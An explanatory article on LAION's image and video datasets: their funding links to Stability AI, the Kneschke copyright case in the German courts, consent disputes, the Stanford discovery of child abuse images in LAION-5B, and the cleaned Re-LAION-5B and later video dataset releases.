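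Several parties paid for the dataset, and the often-repeated total of about $10,000 is too low if it is meant to cover everything. The $5,000 donation and Mostaque's GPU time come to at least $14,000, before counting Hugging Face's donation or the machines that volunteers lent. The datasheet published with the LAION-5B paper lists Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors. Mostaque could fairly say that his company helped finance the dataset, but if he meant that it paid for all of it, he was taking credit for work that others had funded first. He had reason to overstate the company's role because he was looking for investors, while LAION had reason to understate it because it was defending itself in court.

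LAION relied heavily on public supercomputers to train its later models. One was Jülich's JUWELS, which Helmholtz described as Germany's most powerful machine for deep learning. LAION and Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, also received 6 million GPU hours on Summit, an American government supercomputer. Stability AI's entire cluster of 5,600 GPUs would have needed more than six weeks to supply that many hours, though Summit's chips were older. LAION could have survived losing Stability AI, but it would have had to drop or delay some projects.

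None of these sources shows Stability AI giving LAION orders. LAION told the court that neither the company nor any of its legal representatives was a member of the association, but that statement does not cover ordinary employees. When a devmio interviewer called Rombach, whose model had moved to Stability AI, a member of LAION's team, Schuhmann did not correct the description. Overlapping staff don't amount to control, but they make it less likely that the two groups planned entirely independently.

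Stability AI clearly gained from LAION's work, as did other companies. Google acknowledged using LAION's data to help train its image generators Imagen and Parti. This counts against the idea that LAION was a satellite of Stability AI, which would hardly have let an organization it controlled supply a competitor for free. It doesn't weaken Baio's complaint, which is about commercial use in general. The valuation Stability AI was seeking wasn't profit, and the company also needed Rombach's research and a lot of computing power. Still, investors' money went to the companies behind image generators, while the people who assembled the free data got mostly reputation and, in a few cases, jobs.

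### Kneschke v. LAION

The dispute began when Kneschke asked LAION to delete his pictures from its datasets. LAION answered that it stored only links and had nothing to delete, and its lawyers sent him an invoice for €979 for making an unjustified claim, according to *LAION Roars*. His lawsuit concerned the copy LAION had made earlier, when it had to download a picture to check whether it matched its description. Wolters Kluwer's *Machine readable or not?*, a report on the hearing of July 2024, notes that neither side disputed the download. The file was a watermarked preview from a stock agency's website, whose terms banned scraping by automated programs.

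German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Section 44b applies to anyone, including companies, unless the rights holder has reserved the use. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Section 60d covers research organisations, and rights holders can't opt out of it. An organisation can qualify by pursuing non-commercial purposes. It loses the exception if it works with a private company that has both a decisive influence on it and preferential access to its research results.

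Kneschke's side argued that LAION failed this test because of its ties to the company, the $5,000 deal, and team members who worked for big technology firms. LAION replied that its members were volunteers and had to earn a living somewhere. It also pointed out that Kneschke himself made money from AI-generated pictures.

On 27 September 2024 the Regional Court dismissed the suit. It held that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but that section 60d allowed the copy. *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that the court gave great weight to the fact that LAION gave the dataset away and that no commercial entity controlled its operations. The court rejected the argument that members' paid jobs made LAION commercial. It doubted that section 44b would have allowed the copy, because the agency's ban might have counted as a valid reservation of rights.

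The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. Its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht*, treats making the dataset as applied research. The court held that this was so even though commercial providers could use the data, because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. It went further than the first court by holding that section 44b also applied. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the agency had written its ban in ordinary language, which the judges thought software could not reliably interpret in 2021.

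Two courts have accepted LAION's independence for the purposes of section 60d. Their findings carry some weight because Kneschke had every reason to look for evidence against it. But the test is easier to pass than the everyday meaning of "independent" suggests. A company that funded everything but stayed out of decisions would not trigger the exclusion. Early access alone would not trigger it either, so LAION could still have won even if the $5,000 deal was exactly as Kneschke described.

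The case also concerns downloads made in the second half of 2021, when Mostaque had only just arrived. LAION-Aesthetics and the large cluster came later, and they are the strongest evidence for the view that the two organisations grew too close. Decisive influence is a high bar in any case. A lender of GPUs can affect what volunteers work on without giving any instructions, because the loan affects which experiments they can run.

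The rulings support part of Baio's argument. LAION's non-commercial status decided the first judgment, much as he had predicted, though he was not writing about German law. But that protection does not cover companies that use the dataset. LAION distributes links, so a company that trains on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal ground for copying them. And if the Higher Regional Court is right about section 44b, a company could lawfully have copied this photograph in 2021 without a non-profit's involvement. The laundering charge is strongest where a rights holder has properly opted out, because a research body may still collect and sort works that a company may not.

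Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a picture-industry association's translation of the court's announcement, summarises the appeal court's reasoning that an open-source approach makes results available to everyone, including companies. At the hearing on 3 September 2026, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training on it. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, which means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

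Koch also said that the judges would have to ask the European Court of Justice about any open questions, because the German rules implement an EU directive. Six days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to do so, and that the research exception was among the issues. Zeitgeistish (2026) gives the date of the decision as 17 December 2026 in the headline of *Fotos für KI-Training*. If the judges refer the case that day, LAION and Kneschke will probably wait more than a year for the European court's answer, and the German court will still have to rule on the photograph after that.

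## Consent and harmful images in LAION's data

The Kneschke case is about whether LAION could lawfully copy one photograph. It does not settle who was responsible for keeping abusive material out of LAION's data, or whether LAION should have asked permission from the people who took the pictures or appear in them. Schuhmann spoke about both questions in early 2023, months before anyone systematically searched the data for child abuse images.

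The "fair game" view that Bloomberg attributed to Schuhmann covered not only shops and news sites but also art platforms such as DeviantArt, from which LAION had collected pictures. He told the reporters that he knew of no links to child nudity in the dataset and promised to remove any immediately. Reviewing all 5.85 billion pictures by hand would take about 185 years at one per second, so screening had to rely on automatic filters.

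Schuhmann left violent images in the data on purpose. In the profile that Gulf News reprinted, he said LAION could have filtered them out, but keeping them would speed up the development of software that detects violence. Such software does need examples, but LAION gave the same data to people building image generators, and the reporters found it easy to make fake Islamic State beheading photos with Stable Diffusion. LAION could have offered the violent images separately to researchers working on detection.

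He described the problem a little differently to MLcon, as "questionable images" that LAION had been unable to filter. He pointed to a disclaimer that LAION-5B was a research dataset and that users should filter and examine it thoroughly before putting it into a product. Later in the interview, though, he said that many companies and private people could benefit from LAION's datasets. He had also sent LAION-Aesthetics to Rombach's team himself, so he can't have been surprised that the data ended up in products.

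Google, which used LAION-400M, audited the dataset, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and kept its first Imagen model private. Yacine Jernite, who leads the Machine Learning and Society team at Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that a model is "a very direct reflection of what it's trained on", and that users will always get round guardrails added afterwards. Gil Elbaz, the founder of Common Crawl, doubted that anyone could directly link a model's output to its training data.

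### Finding and removing a picture

Schuhmann's main defence was transparency. He told MLcon that people can use LAION-5B's links to find where a picture of theirs appears on the web and ask the site's owner to take it down. He praised Have I Been Trained, a search tool that a group of artists had built with LAION's open code. He told Bloomberg that nobody could do the same with DALL-E 2, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in its training data.

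Abeba Birhane, a Mozilla Foundation researcher who has studied LAION's data, told Bloomberg that the field had made a tradition of assuming it didn't need to ask people or even inform them, which she called a "sense of entitlement". A search tool doesn't resolve this objection, because it helps people only after their data has been collected, and only if they have heard of the dataset. Schuhmann's remedy is also hard for photographers and artists to follow, because they need their work online to sell it.

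Kneschke found "heaps" of his photographs with the tool Schuhmann had praised. When he asked for their removal, LAION's lawyers sent him the bill. PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023) puts it at €887, or about $980, so the €979 in *LAION Roars* is probably a dollar amount with the wrong symbol. The lawyers were right that LAION had no pictures to delete, but it could still have deleted the links, as it offers to do in other cases. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, EU citizens can request the removal of an entry if the picture shows them, which makes removal easier for people in photographs than for photographers.

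In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 identifiable photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after reviewing fewer than 6,000 entries. Some came from family blogs, and many did not seem to appear in ordinary online searches. One showed a two-year-old with her newborn sister, and the accompanying information named both girls and the hospital. LAION confirmed the findings and promised to remove the photos, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, which it called the most effective protection.

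Deleting a photo at its source does protect it from every later scraper. But a parent who posted a birth photo for relatives ten years ago had no reason to expect it in an AI dataset, or to look for it there.

### The Stanford study

In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began looking for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had seen a suspicious caption. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he started with the pictures LAION's software had scored as most likely to be unsafe for work. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches.

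He then searched for pictures whose CLIP embeddings resembled those of the confirmed images. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. He also used a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list. The Stanford researchers never viewed the material themselves.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported 3,226 images suspected to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this an undercount, partly because about 30 percent of the links he checked no longer worked. His gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

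The confirmed images made up about one in 5.8 million entries. Thiel didn't claim that they explained why image generators could produce abuse material, since a model can also combine adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children. He thought they probably had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly. He also blamed the people who trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on both adult pornography and pictures of children.

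The findings test what Schuhmann had said in April. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 Discord message from LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, who wrote that the group had tried to eliminate such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". So LAION knew of the risk, though Schuhmann may well not have known of any actual case.

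Schuhmann's promise of immediate removal looks weaker. In August 2022 someone used Hugging Face to report an entry whose caption suggested paedophilia. One of LAION-5B's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. It isn't clear when the report reached LAION, but a seven-month wait for an answer is inconsistent with immediate removal.

The filters had a more basic fault because, according to Thiel, LAION had searched for terms such as "underaged", a legal concept that an image model can't really recognize. LAION's general score for unsafe content had worked quite well, with most of the abuse images Thiel found scoring above 90 percent, but LAION left users to decide which images to exclude.

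### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the study came out. In its statement, LAION (2023) declared "zero tolerance" for illegal content, repeated that it offered only links, and described its own filters as rigorous. It didn't answer further questions from Fortune (2023). The statement came from the organisation, not Schuhmann. *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, the Associated Press report by O'Brien and Hadero (2023), quotes him only from an interview earlier that year, in which he said AI would be "much safer and much more fair" if the whole public could benefit from it.

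Common Crawl and Stability AI also shifted responsibility to others. Common Crawl's director told the same reporters that LAION should have filtered the data it took. Stability AI pointed out that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that worried Thiel most.

LAION hoped to finish its review in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find child abuse images in training data for AI image generators*, but it took until 30 August. The new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, leaves out 2,236 links that matched fingerprints supplied by the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel. LAION could check for matches without opening any images because it had computed fingerprints for them in early 2023 to protect the dataset against tampering.

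If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone with an old copy could have identified them by comparing the two versions. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, which hides the illegal links among harmless ones. It released a research version and a stricter one without most of the pornography. To download either, users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions.

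LAION (2024) calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and says the number refutes claims that there were many thousands. That conclusion is too strong, because the number is an upper bound only for the known files LAION could match. The fingerprints it used match only exact copies of catalogued images, so they would miss resized copies and any abuse images that the partner organisations hadn't catalogued.

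LAION also complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers usually warn an organisation before they publish, and an earlier warning could have stopped new downloads sooner, though it couldn't have recalled copies already downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that he hadn't contacted LAION beforehand and hadn't meant the study as "some kind of gotcha".

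ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that he later praised the cleaned dataset but said the "tainted models" still had to be withdrawn. Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face the day before Re-LAION-5B appeared, but by then many people had copies on their own computers.

### Whether openness helped

Thiel agrees with Schuhmann on one important point. He told Hendrix that he could do the study only because the data was open, and that he suspected closed models had the same problem to varying degrees. In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), Human Rights Watch also says its research was possible only because the data was open, and adds that companies' private datasets "continue to go unexamined". Both had just exposed serious faults in LAION's work and had no reason to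 favor it.

LAION-5B had been public for 21 months when the study appeared, and by April 2023 people had downloaded it thousands of times. Thiel told the Associated Press that such a dataset, if anyone made it at all, should have stayed within a research operation, and that nobody should have released it openly without much more rigorous checks. An audit requires access for auditors, a much smaller group than everyone with an internet connection. LAION now makes a similar distinction in its rules for Re-LAION-5B.

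A complete PhotoDNA scan was impractical for LAION's volunteers in 2022, because it would have taken about 37 years at the service's default limit of five pictures a second. Thiel says that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out all known abuse images while it was collecting the data. That may be optimistic, because the results depend heavily on whose list is used. In 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation's lists produced only 18 matches, compared with 1,129 from the Canadian centre's.

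More simply, and without a partner, LAION could have dropped every picture that its own software rated as almost certainly unsafe. This would have removed most of the abuse images Thiel later found, along with a great deal of legal pornography, and left the rest of the dataset largely intact. Even the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B lost only about 3 percent of the original entries to its safety filter. The dataset's openness made the discovery possible, but LAION could have prevented most of the harm before release and still published an open dataset.

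### The Big Video Dataset

LAION's 2025 project on recognising emotions, EmoNet, used computer-generated faces and voices for its test sets, so it didn't need to collect recordings of real people in distress. LAION went back to collecting from the web for its Big Video Dataset of August 2026.

Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) say in *LAION-BVD* that they applied no additional safety filters when collecting the videos, because YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion already moderate uploads. YouTube, the source of 97 percent of the videos, is better policed than the open web, but Thiel had found abuse images on mainstream platforms too. He told Hendrix that platforms usually check files at upload, so they can miss material that is older than their checks or that experts identified only later. The videos in the dataset span almost two decades. In 2024 LAION advised anyone building a dataset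 from the web to check files against child-protection organisations' fingerprint lists, but its announcement of the video dataset doesn't mention such a check.

LAION's terms of use are stricter for the video dataset than for Re-LAION-5B. It released Re-LAION-5B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and only advised against using it in products. It limits the video dataset to research and forbids commercial use. It also asks users to respect creators' rights and the platforms' terms, a request in tension with the team's own methods. YouTube's terms generally forbid downloading videos without permission, and the team used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which routes traffic through home internet connections, to keep its access to the videos reliable.

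LAION no longer publishes only links. Its FAQ still says that any dataset containing images comes from someone else, but LAION's *Dataset Versions* offers 55 million video clips and 300 million still frames as media files, and research institutions can request the 80 million full videos. This weakens the remedy Schuhmann described to MLcon, which was to have a picture taken down at its source. Because LAION-5B held only links, removing a picture also kept it from anyone who tried to download it later. Someone who deletes a video from YouTube today may still appear in LAION's copy.
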